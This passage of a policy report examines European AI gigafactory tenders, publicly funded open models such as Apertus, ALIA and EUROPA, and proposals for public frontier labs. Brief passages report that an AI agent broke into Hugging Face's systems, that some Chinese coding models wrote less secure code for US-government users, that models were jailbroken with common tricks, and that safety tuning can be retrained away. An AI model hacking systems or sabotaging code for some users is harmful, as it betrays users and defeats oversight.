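Formal bids were slower to arrive. Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had received none and was moving the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids at that point may mean little, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave medium-scale bidders until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their national budgets and confirm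 their contributions, but kept the 3 December deadline for large-scale sites. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that the large-scale deadline had been extended again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare.

Several groups have announced plans to bid:

- Spain is competing for a large-scale site with a consortium of the national and Catalan governments, Telefónica, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS and the AI firm Multiverse Computing.
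- The telecoms companies Telia and Nokia, the British cloud company Nscale and two smaller partners want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes.
- The French telecoms groups Orange and Iliad belong to a consortium called AION.
- České Radiokomunikace, a Czech broadcasting and data-centre company, plans a site near Prague.

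TelecomTV also links Vodafone to a possible German bid with the construction firm Hochtief. Deutsche Telekom was still undecided in November because it doubted the economics.

The Czech company is already building its data centre and will open it even if its bid fails, according to e15. Public money would therefore buy access and some influence over a site that would exist anyway. Deutsche Telekom, by contrast, may not build unless the terms improve. The Commission can't easily tell which companies would build regardless, because every bidder has a reason to sound reluctant.

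A gigafactory could make European governments less dependent on American cloud companies for computing. But the programme needs European companies to agree to build, so it relies on private investment from the start, which is close to the position Lindblom described.

### What an anchor customer can demand

The public side is well protected against an operator that fails to deliver. EuroHPC JU will inspect the site before payments start, and the operator can claim money each quarter only for services it has provided. In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU said it expected penalties, or even termination, if a consortium abandoned a phase that already had funding. EU courts would decide contract disputes.

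The operator also can't easily raise prices. Bidders must quote an hourly price for each type of chip for the whole contract, and the cost per unit of performance can't go up in phase 2. If a global shortage doubled the market price of computing, public users would still pay the quoted price. But if the market price fell, which is a real possibility over five years as better chips come out, a government might pay more than an ordinary customer who signed up later.

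A Public Governance Body, with one member from the Commission and one from each government that buys computing time, can block any substantial change in a gigafactory's ownership or financial structure that affects European interests, any significant change of purpose, and any sensitive deal with a foreign customer. According to EuroHPC JU's slides, the operator would also need permission to move the processors elsewhere. An American company would therefore need the body's approval to buy a gigafactory, but not to buy an ordinary European data centre.

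Public bodies have much less say over how a gigafactory is used from day to day. A government might need most of one for two months to train a national model, but the tender specifications ask the operator to give such work priority only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", and by mutual agreement. If a bank had booked the same weeks, the government could ask for them but not insist. EuroHPC JU has more control over the supercomputers it owns, and has reserved part of that network for EUROPA.

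A gigafactory needs buyers for the computing time that the public sector doesn't purchase, and Open Future's main objection is that the call allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers too. They may run their part of the site independently, and the rules on European control need not cover the services they sell from it, so Europe could end up subsidising buildings for the companies it wants to depend on less. Open Future notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent much of Europe's new data-centre capacity, because operators recover their investment faster with such large tenants.

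The call includes some safeguards. The coordinator of each consortium must be under European control, all users on the site, including hyperscalers' customers, must pass the same screening, and bidders must explain how they will broaden their customer base over time. But bidders could struggle to find more European customers, and Fakti.bg's sources say that few companies want to rent computing to train their own models. If the sources are right, an operator may have to choose between renting to hyperscalers and leaving its data halls empty, and no public body could reasonably demand that it turn the hyperscalers away.

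A public buyer's threat to cancel would be weak while computing capacity is scarce, because the operator could replace the buyer within weeks. When demand is low, the buyer's guaranteed payments may keep the site open, so the operator has to take its demands seriously.

Even then the sums are modest. In phase 1, EU and national payments total about €40 million a year for a medium site and €80 million for a large one, if governments only match the EU's share. That would matter to an operator, but a few hyperscaler contracts could easily be worth more. The contract also gives public bodies no control over whether the owner later builds another site in Europe.

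Public bodies' one other option in a dispute would be to use the machines they already own. If public money bought a third of a medium gigafactory's time in phase 1, public bodies would get the equivalent of about 8,300 H100 chips, and JUPITER alone has nearly three times as many. Even a third is a generous assumption, because the price must also cover electricity and staff. Opening and expanding all seven sites would shift the balance toward the gigafactories, since a third of their combined minimum would be about 200,000, but most of that depends on a budget that Europe has not yet agreed.

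## Publicly developed open models

EUROPA will train its model on Europe's public supercomputers, and other public institutions have already trained models on similar machines. The results of those models are the best evidence so far of what a state gets when it pays for the model as well as the computer.

### Public money, public control and open weights

Whether a model is public is separate from whether it is open. A model is publicly funded if taxpayers pay for much of the work or supply the machines. It is publicly governed if an institution that answers to the public decides what the model is for and when to replace it. A fully open model, unlike one with only open weights, comes with its training data and code. Cominassi and Bani warn in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* that a taxpayer-funded model can still be closed, impossible to audit and shaped by its builder.

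| Model | Publicly funded | Publicly governed | Open weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | No | No | No | No |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | No | No | Yes | No |
| OLMo 3.1 (Allen Institute for AI) | Mostly not | No | Yes | Yes |
| BgGPT (INSAIT, Bulgaria) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| EUROPA (planned) | Partly | Partly | Promised | Promised |
| ALIA (Spain) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
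| Apertus (Switzerland) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, describes openness as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no property, and gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which Nvidia publishes much but not all of the training data. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, want developers to publish the training recipe (the exact steps and settings) and the written principles that guide the model's behaviour, as well as the weights, data and code.

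A perfect score on openness doesn't guarantee that people can use a model. In the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) distinguish an open licence from real access, which also requires data, computers and expertise. No AI system has yet been recognised under the international standard for digital public goods.

### How Switzerland built Apertus

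Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) also lists contributors from several other universities, and two of the project's advisers work at a law firm. The team released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5, which also accepts images and sound, followed in July 2026.

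The team set itself strict rules about data. It trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens of text, only from permissively licensed sources, and removed personal information. It also respected opt-outs, the machine-readable notices that tell crawlers to stay away from a website, and applied them retroactively. If a newspaper put up such a notice in 2025, the team had to remove its articles from copies that crawlers had made years earlier. This was impossible for some image collections, which record only where an image is hosted and not who owns it.

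Another measure limits copying. A language model is normally trained to predict every token in its training text, and may end up able to reproduce whole passages. Apertus is trained to predict only some of the tokens, with a random subset left out, so it is much less likely to repeat a text word for word.

Training version 1.5 took about 2 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, with the larger model training on about 2,000 chips at a time. Xu and colleagues estimate that this used 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 5 for the first version, which the team trained from scratch. The project's allocation was 9 million chip-hours, more than four times what the main training runs used. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the whole allocation would cost $27 million, excluding salaries. Anthropic spent over 200 times as much on training, research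 and internal use in the first half of 2026.

The Apertus team had a small budget and a shared machine, Alps, and its published account of its mistakes shows how these limits affected the model. The first run of the smaller model failed partly because its launch scripts missed the English web pages, mathematics and code, which were scattered across staff members' personal directories. For about two weeks another project needed all of Alps, so Apertus could train only at night and at weekends. The team then stopped training the larger model after half the planned amount of text, images and sound so that work on the next version could begin. This is one reason the larger model is little better than the smaller one at understanding images and sound.

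### How good is it?

Xu and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter Apertus with other open models. All the models answered without reasoning at length first. The table gives percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 3.1 | K2-V2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 70 | 70 | 32 | 70 | 31 |
| Hard general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
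| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 72.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 96.4 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 92.0 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved a great deal in ten months, but Google's Gemma 4 beats it on all of these tests, including the questions about Switzerland, with fewer than half the parameters.

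The comparison included no closed models, and Gemma 4 isn't the strongest open one. A separate index that combines many tests gives a rough idea of how far ahead the strongest models are. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, at 65 points on that index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight one, at 47.

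Part of the usual explanation for Apertus's scores is that using only clean data lowers a model's quality. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus, told Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the* that a truly open developer has to do without some data, and that performance suffers. Comparison with K2-V2 suggests that this is only part of the explanation. K2-V2, from a research institute at a state-founded university in Abu Dhabi, is also fully open and is the same size as Apertus, yet it scores 22 points higher in graduate-level science. When both could reason at length, a reasoning model from the K2 family solved 85% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, and Apertus solved 28%.

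So a publicly backed, fully open model can do much better than Apertus. The Swiss opt-out rules may account for some of the difference, but the test scores don't show how much is due to them and how much to other causes. Xu and colleagues think one other cause is that a setting controlling how fast the larger model learns was too low.

The scores also don't measure some of what the Swiss wanted. Bilingual readers judged Apertus's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. The first version received 51.8 points out of 100 and version 1.5 received 77.1, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, a Swiss trade-press article. Few commercial developers would work on translation into such a small language. But Apertus still makes up facts. On one set of short factual questions, the larger version 1.5 answered 60% wrong and 23% right,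 and declined to answer the rest. An office that used it to look things up would need to supply the documents and check the answers against them.

### Who uses it

Swissinfo reports that developers downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, and its community manager knows of at least 70 outside deployments. One downloaded copy may serve thousands of people or nobody. As a rough comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had 6 million downloads in one month in 2025.

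The clearest public-sector case is the canton of Ticino, which chose Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't easily send them to a commercial service. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another user, the Basel news site Bajour, whose journalists use the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

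Firms that advise Swiss clients disagree about Apertus. Artificialy, a Ticino company, often prefers it for translation but finds it behind other open models at multi-step tasks. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, but had not used it for any client because too many answers contained claims that the sources didn't support. Some of the errors came from the software around the model. One wrong answer about Zurich's population was partly due to the search system picking an outdated page.

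Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ticino's translators show that a weaker model can still be the right choice for an office with narrow needs and sensitive documents. For most other offices, Gemma 4 on the same machine would be at least as private and, judging by these scores, better.

### ALIA and EUROPA

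Spain took a similar approach to Switzerland's with ALIA. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates the project and trained its models on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in the EuroHPC network. The models cover Spanish and the co-official languages Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. When the government presented ALIA in January 2025, it also announced pilots of an internal chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors spot heart failure early.

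Cominassi and Bani use ALIA as an example of what public investment can build, but it is less useful as an example of what such investment achieves. Xu and colleagues did not include ALIA in their main comparisons, and the announcement of the Spanish tax agency's pilot doesn't show how many officials use the chatbot or how often it is wrong. Bulgaria's tax agency has a similar assistant adapted from Google's Gemma, so comparing the two would show whether Spanish officials gained anything from a model trained from scratch.

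EUROPA is far more ambitious. In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (19 June 2026), the European Commission promises a model of more than 400 billion parameters that will perform at the forefront of global AI. Domyn, the Milan company in charge, has built large models before, including one with 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Its partner is Fraunhofer, the German research organisation.

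Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, promised in late June to release the model within a year, Marchandon reported for Reuters in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. Sharka said the team would train it from scratch and make it fully reproducible, and that he expected the first agreements to get data from governments within weeks. Outsiders can't test these promises until the model is released, which should be by June 2027.

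If the whole EuroHPC network had the capacity of three JUPITERs, or 72,000 H100 chips, EUROPA's prize of 2.5% would be 1,800 chips, or about 16 million chip-hours over the year. That is less than twice Apertus's allocation, for a model nearly six times as large. EUROPA's developers intend to use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token, so the compute needed won't rise sixfold. But the prize leaves little room for a failed run like the one the Swiss had to restart.

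Public control is also weaker than in Switzerland or Spain. The Commission set the conditions, but Domyn leads the work, and its backers include G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. If the model is as open as Sharka promised, a government that dislikes Domyn's next decision can keep developing the published version itself, but it can't make Domyn build the next one.

Anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Xu and colleagues therefore think the main protection against criminal use of Apertus is that it isn't capable enough to help much. The Commission could not rely on that protection if EUROPA reached the frontier.

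### Weights are free, answers are not

Sharka said that governments and companies would be able to run EUROPA's model on their own machines "at no cost". He can only have meant that the licence would be free, since they would still have to pay for chips and electricity.

The cost of running a model depends heavily on its size. The smaller Apertus fits on one H100 chip, while the larger needs two, which cost about $53,000 to run all year at $3 per chip-hour. A single copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs seventy chips, which cost about $1.8 million a year. A busy government would need several copies, and three would use almost as many chip-hours in a year as the main training runs for Apertus 1.5.

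Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models need public funding because they cost more to use than open-source software. Anyone with a laptop can use most open-source programs, but open weights are of no use until someone pays to run them, adapt them and connect them to other tools, and few organisations can do so at scale. Tan and colleagues compare open weights to a library whose books are free but which has grown so large that readers can't find one without hiring a private guide. They add that public research money sometimes covers training models but seldom covers running them, and they want governments to pay for both.

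Apertus users currently pay in different ways. Ticino has an in-house service. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* describes a private company, Phoeniqs, that hosts the model in Zurich and Basel and targets banks and hospitals. Public AI, the project's official international host, lets anyone chat with the model for free, as described in its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Public AI therefore has to find the money elsewhere, and its bill grows with every new user.

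The toughest objection that Tan and colleagues answer is that private hosting of open models already works. They reply that today's availability may not last, because hosting companies come and go and some licences let the developer withdraw permission. That is a better reason to avoid depending on one host than for the state to become one, since any company with servers can offer the same downloaded model. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that competition among hosts pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, but Tan and colleagues concede that public money for hosting would help companies such as Meta by making their models cheaper to use.

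The better argument for public hosting is that computing capacity may run short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. In a shortage, private hosts can raise prices or favour larger customers, and a ministry with its own chips would avoid both. Europe's gigafactory plan already includes money for running models as well as training them.

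### Why not use somebody else's weights?

A government that has to pay to run a model anyway could save the cost of training by running the best one it can download. Downloadable models have become very good. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, up slightly from the three-month average it estimated the previous autumn. Raschka put the gap at about three months in early December.

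Other measurements show a larger lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models, deliberately or not, to the public questions. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert estimates that open models have always been six to eighteen months behind. The lag may grow, because Chinese labs are losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of closed models, which some of them have allegedly used for training. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of up to nine months.

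Even so, Apertus compares badly with other free models, which are less than a year behind the best American models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company that likes Apertus and sells services based on it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind at launch. A finance minister could reasonably ask why the state should pay for it.

One reply is that the free models may stop coming. Tan and colleagues point out that a company like Meta can end its releases or tighten its licence whenever it likes. Downloaded weights would keep working, so the loss would be gradual, and developers in China, America and Europe are unlikely to all stop at once. Public training is therefore a kind of insurance that mainly preserves the ability to train another model. If $27 million of computing keeps a team in Zurich and Lausanne that could do that in an emergency, the cost is small for a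 rich country. The policy can be worthwhile even if Apertus isn't the best model available, but the team must be able to catch up quickly, and that ability is untested.

The origin of the best open models gives states another reason to hesitate. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. It cites American government tests from 2025 in which the most secure model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, against 8% for American models. Attackers were also 12 times as likely to take control of software agents built on DeepSeek's models as of those built on American ones. In 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen found that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure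 code when told that the user worked for the US government.

For a ministry, insecure code is a bigger concern than jailbreaks, because it could do real damage, while a civil servant drafting letters is unlikely to trick the assistant into explaining a crime. Open weights alone don't explain these weaknesses, since an open model from OpenAI resisted attacks at least as well as any of DeepSeek's in the same tests. The Manhattan Institute also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, though one would be very hard to find.

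Italy and Czechia already restrict using DeepSeek's models over the internet but allow people to run them on local machines, which addresses data leaks but not bad code. A government that distrusts Chinese weights altogether can use Gemma 4 or Amazon's Ergo and accept a longer lag, but these models are American, and a European state may want to avoid those too.

Foreign open models are sometimes more useful than closed ones. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that it could run on its own servers.

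The last reply is that whoever trains a model chooses its data and its values. The Swiss team's results weaken the case for training from scratch to control values. The team wrote a charter of principles and measured how well the model's answers followed it. The larger model scored 42% after its first round of instruction and 72% after the later rounds, which use far less computing than the original training. A government could put a foreign model through similar rounds with its own charter. Some of the foreign model's traits may survive, but a public model can also pick up traits its developers did not intend. Apertus 1.5 sometimes responds that another company made it, although the team found nothing in the later training data that would teach it this. A plausible source is text written by other companies' models, which is now all over the web.

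Access to training data is a better reason to develop models publicly. Retraining Gemma or Kimi doesn't reveal what it originally learned from, which matters to a court, a hospital or a researcher who needs to know whether a test question was in the training text. Teo gave access to this data as the reason AI Singapore chose Apertus. The Swiss also publish versions of Apertus saved partway through training, so researchers can see when a harmful behavior first appears. Weights alone are enough for a government that only wants a good assistant, but not for one that wants independent knowledge of how models develop.

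### Trading antitrust relief for weights

The Manhattan Institute proposes that the United States secure a steady supply of open models by offering labs antitrust protection in exchange. The leading labs want Congress to grant this protection when they cooperate on security, including against the theft of their models and against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Any lab that used the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute objects that current American releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around the next one.

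This would address the worry that releases might stop, at almost no cost to the taxpayer. The difficulty is choosing a model that is good enough to compete with the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, but not so good that it gives away what the lab wants to protect. The Manhattan Institute believes that such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. The range could also disappear quickly, because by the time a model is judged harmless, Chinese developers may already have overtaken it. And a lab that found the schedule too burdensome could give up the protection.

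Legal permission for the labs to cooperate, even if Congress limits it to security, would also give them a regular occasion to talk, which could make it easier for them all to refuse to follow the same rule. A ministry that already had open model weights would have less to fear from a joint refusal, but only for work those models can do.

The proposal also works only for a government that can offer the labs something they want. The US government can offer relief from American antitrust law, but the Swiss and Spanish governments can't, so they would get whatever models became available under the American schedule, for as long as Congress kept the deal in force.

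## Public and non-profit laboratories at the frontier

The teams behind Apertus and ALIA work inside universities and computing centres that have many other responsibilities. A frontier laboratory needs permanent research staff, a budget that lasts for years and reliable access to computing power. Seven European states have agreed to set up such a laboratory, and Germany is paying private teams in the hope that three of them will become frontier labs. In the United States, several writers want the government to build a frontier model itself.

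### Who owns it, who pays and who decides on release

A public frontier lab, in the full sense, belongs to public bodies, runs mostly on public money, and leaves release decisions to people who answer to a public body. An owner can close or sell the lab, and a funder can stop paying. Whoever controls release decides who may use a model, how soon and on what terms. This control affects ministries most directly. The British tax authority, for example, had to ask Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos.

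A non-profit lab isn't necessarily public. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New York Times in 2021 that it had sought public funding before turning to investors. "There was no interest," he said (quoted in Tan, Jackson and colleagues, *Airbus for AI*, 2025). OpenAI had a non-profit mission but needed money for chips, and the investors who supplied that money gained influence over the company.

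### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission in Paris in December 2026, according to the Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

Under the plan, the states will pool computing time in a new European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal structure that lets EU countries run a joint project. The consortium will own the non-profit European company that does the research. Other states can join later. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, including the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, will help choose the lab's director, its first research topics and the rules for sharing out public machines.

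States will therefore own the lab, but companies have made the firmest promises to pay for it. According to Libnanews, the announcement of their five-year, €800 million pledge doesn't break the sum down by company or specify how much cash the lab will receive. The states are still studying their own contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year, which would be eleven times the allocation for Apertus and equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. At the $1.50 an hour that *Airbus for AI* assumes, it would be worth $150 million a year, roughly the annual value of the private pledge. If the states deliver less, the lab will run mainly on voluntary contributions from companies.

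AMD, one of the founding partners, sells the chips such a lab runs on. Researchers who spend their first years writing software for AMD's processors will have a reason to keep buying them, just as American academics may stay with the cloud company that gave them free credits. This incentive also has a benefit, because Europe depends far more on Nvidia than on AMD.

The usefulness of the computing hours also depends on how many supercomputers they are spread across. The lab could use a hundred million hours on many supercomputers for hundreds of medium-sized experiments, but not for one very large training run. The states haven't yet named the sites.

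Nobody has settled the rules on release either. The founders want open science but also want to create companies when results have commercial value. Libnanews points out that these aims can conflict and that the announcement doesn't specify licences for results, models or weights. A spin-off company with exclusive rights to a model could refuse to supply a university or ministry, even though public money had paid for the research.

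The project has become less ambitious since its planners first described it. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, welcomed an earlier version that France, Germany and the Commission intended to launch in the first quarter of 2026. That version had "Frontier" in its name, where the current one has "Future", and its stated aim was to develop models that "push the frontiers of AI". The project launched in December instead, and the lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

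The narrower aim makes financial sense. CFG cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and says the cost of developing one rises 3.5-fold each year. The French presidency values EFAI's total initial resources at a little over €1 billion. At that rate, a fixed annual budget that could pay for one frontier model in the first year would cover only about 1/150 of the cost of one in the fifth. The lab will do better in fields where private companies haven't already spent tens of billions. One is models of the physical world, which can predict how a scene will change after a robot moves something.

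Because of this choice, the lab won't produce an assistant that a tax office can use, and its staff, who study robots and simulations, will learn only a little about the language models that officials worry about. Its main benefit to governments, at least for some years, may be a group of experienced researchers who work for a public employer in Europe.

*8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that eighty companies brought about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion to the same Paris conference. That private investment is roughly three times the new lab's resources. The ministers who founded EFAI still want those companies to invest, and a public lab of this size gives them no reason to worry less about whether they do.

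### Germany's competition for new labs

SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, has chosen a cheaper approach. Its *Next Frontier AI* describes a 24-month competition with three stages. Up to ten teams get as much as €3 million each in the first stage. Up to six can then receive €8 million each, and up to three finalists can receive €15.5 million each. The maximum total is €124.5 million before tax.

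A team that won at every stage would collect €26.5 million. At $1.50 an hour, that would rent about twice the computing time that the Swiss allocated to Apertus. The prize money can't pay for a frontier model, and SPRIND doesn't expect it to. SPRIND wants new architectures and training methods, along with a plan for selling them, and excludes small improvements to existing designs. A jury that includes former staff of frontier labs, academics and investors picks the teams. SPRIND hopes to end up with three European frontier labs that can compete internationally once they have raised much more money from investors.

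This is public funding for private labs. SPRIND doesn't run the teams, and after two years investors will provide the funding and have most of the influence. A successful lab would give European governments another supplier and improve their bargaining position, but its owners could sell it. Tan and colleagues cite AMD's 2024 purchase of Silo, a Finnish AI company that had trained models using European public supercomputers, and Google's earlier purchase of DeepMind, a British lab. Without a condition on foreign takeovers, a country can fund a lab's early years and end up buying its products from an American company.

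### An Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues want states to keep a stake in what they fund. In August 2025 they proposed a Public AI Company for "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Britain, modelled on Airbus. In the late 1960s European aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, so France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, pooled money and promised orders. Each country specialised, with Britain building wings, for example, and Spain building tails.

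In the AI version, each country would nominate one organisation, which might be a public laboratory like the Barcelona Supercomputing Center or a private company like Mistral. These organisations would together train base models, share computing capacity and sell one product under one brand. Each would then adapt the model to its country's language and run it in local data centres, much as a national airline operates planes bought from Airbus.

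Tan and colleagues think national laboratories have excellent machines but lack product skills, risk capital and freedom from bureaucracy, and so produce models that people don't use. They think research consortia do worse because they divide a fixed budget among twenty research agendas. EFAI's founders could answer that they have avoided this division by creating one company with its own director. But they have chosen research over products, so the criticism about products still applies to EFAI.

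The proposal would start with ten people working for three months to build a service on existing open models, using about 100,000 GPU-hours at a cost of some $150,000. Tan and colleagues argue that the world has enough good open models for now, so the company should wait until it has customers before spending $2 billion on a new one. This is sensible advice for a government that wants to reduce supply dependence quickly, but it postpones the question of whether middle powers can pay for a frontier model at all.

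The comparison with Airbus has limits. An aircraft stays in service for decades, so a maker that arrives late can still earn back its development costs, while Schneier and Sanders point out that frontier models lose their value within months. Building a model is also harder to divide among countries than building a plane, because training normally takes place in one location. Countries could still specialise by stage, with one doing the main training and another the testing.

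Politics could ruin the company even if the engineering worked. Tan and colleagues draw warnings from Gaia-X, a European cloud project that descended into infighting, and Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt after winning strong political support. To avoid similar failures, they would forbid permanent national quotas, begin with a few labs and agree in advance on how to shut the company down if it failed. The last condition is unusual in industrial policy and probably the hardest to keep, because each government would want to protect its own lab.

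### A partnership led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would jointly pay for the largest training runs. The reason is cost, which rises tenfold with each generation of model in Belfield's table of estimates and projections (in 2023 dollars).

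| Model generation | One training run | The computer cluster it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion |

Anthropic's bill of nearly $6 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 roughly fits the GPT-6 row, if a single training run took a large share of it. EFAI's total announced resources would cover the cheapest run in that row, but not a cluster. The lower rows are extrapolations. Belfield says the case for the partnership would be much weaker if more computing stopped producing better models or if algorithms became much more efficient.

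Belfield ranks private companies, a single national government and the allied partnership as ways to build advanced AI. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

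The F-35 fighter programme is the closest precedent. The United States led it, and allies such as Britain and the Netherlands contributed different amounts, which affected their access to technology and their place in the queue for aircraft. The programme also became notorious for delays and overspending. In the AI version, the clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allied users might access the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country might hold its weights under international monitoring, as power stations do with low-enriched uranium.

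The United States would make the decisions. Belfield considers voting rules but expects Washington to reject any that could let it be outvoted, so allies could only object and, if that failed, leave. An allied ministry would therefore depend on the American government rather than on an American company. Allies have some leverage because a Dutch company makes the machines that print advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips. They could threaten to build their own project, but Belfield doubts that East Asian countries would carry out the threat while they need American help against China.

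Companies would stay in the partnership and profit from it. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, partly because buying the companies would cost trillions. Technology firms also make up about a third of the value of the main American share index, so a government that stopped them from earning money on AI could bring down the stock market. This is investment dependence, though Belfield doesn't mention Lindblom, and it limits how public the project can be.

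The table compares these designs with the public option that Sanders and Schneier have proposed for the United States.

| Design | Owner | Who pays | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | A consortium of states | Companies, plus states if they confirm the computing time | The lab, under rules that nobody has written yet |
| SPRIND's competition | The teams and their investors | The German state for two years, then investors | The companies |
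| Airbus for AI | National organisations, some public and some private | States and customers | Each national organisation, for its own version |
| Allied partnership | States and companies | States and companies | Mainly the US government |
| American public option | Federal or state government | Taxpayers | A public institution |

### Should the American government build a model?

In a May 2026 New York Times column, *There's something else we should be worrying about*, Ezra Klein suggests that "at least one frontier-level model" should be under direct public control. He worries about a divide in which Goldman Sachs can afford enormous amounts of computing and public universities can't. Corporate customers are a safer source of revenue than, say, research on rare diseases, so he expects AI companies to neglect public problems unless the government pays them to work on those problems or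 does the work itself. Sanders and Schneier had already made a similar case in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security, which argues that AI research belongs inside government too, since energy and medical research each have a federal agency.

Much of Klein's agenda doesn't need a government model at the frontier. Klein wants an AI system that would help people with their taxes, and Bulgaria's tax agency already uses an adapted open model to answer its own staff's questions. Klein also credits the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, with making AlphaFold possible. The government paid for that data, and a private lab built the model that predicts protein shapes from it. Universities that lack computing power need that rather than a frontier model. Fewer tasks require a frontier model, and they include the hardest scientific problems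 and the search for weaknesses in government software.

B Cavello, who directs work on emerging technologies at the Aspen Institute, would spread AI capability more widely instead of building one national model. In an interview for Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), Cavello describes an effort by Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and other organisations, to combine many open-source developers' work into a complete set of AI tools. The aim is to ensure that the big companies "aren't the only players in town". This costs less than a frontier lab but doesn't help a government that needs the best model.

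Opponents doubt that a government could build a frontier model. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicts in the Washington Examiner article *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that a government model "would be obsolete before it was finished". He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, and the tax agency's struggle to replace software written in a nearly extinct programming language.

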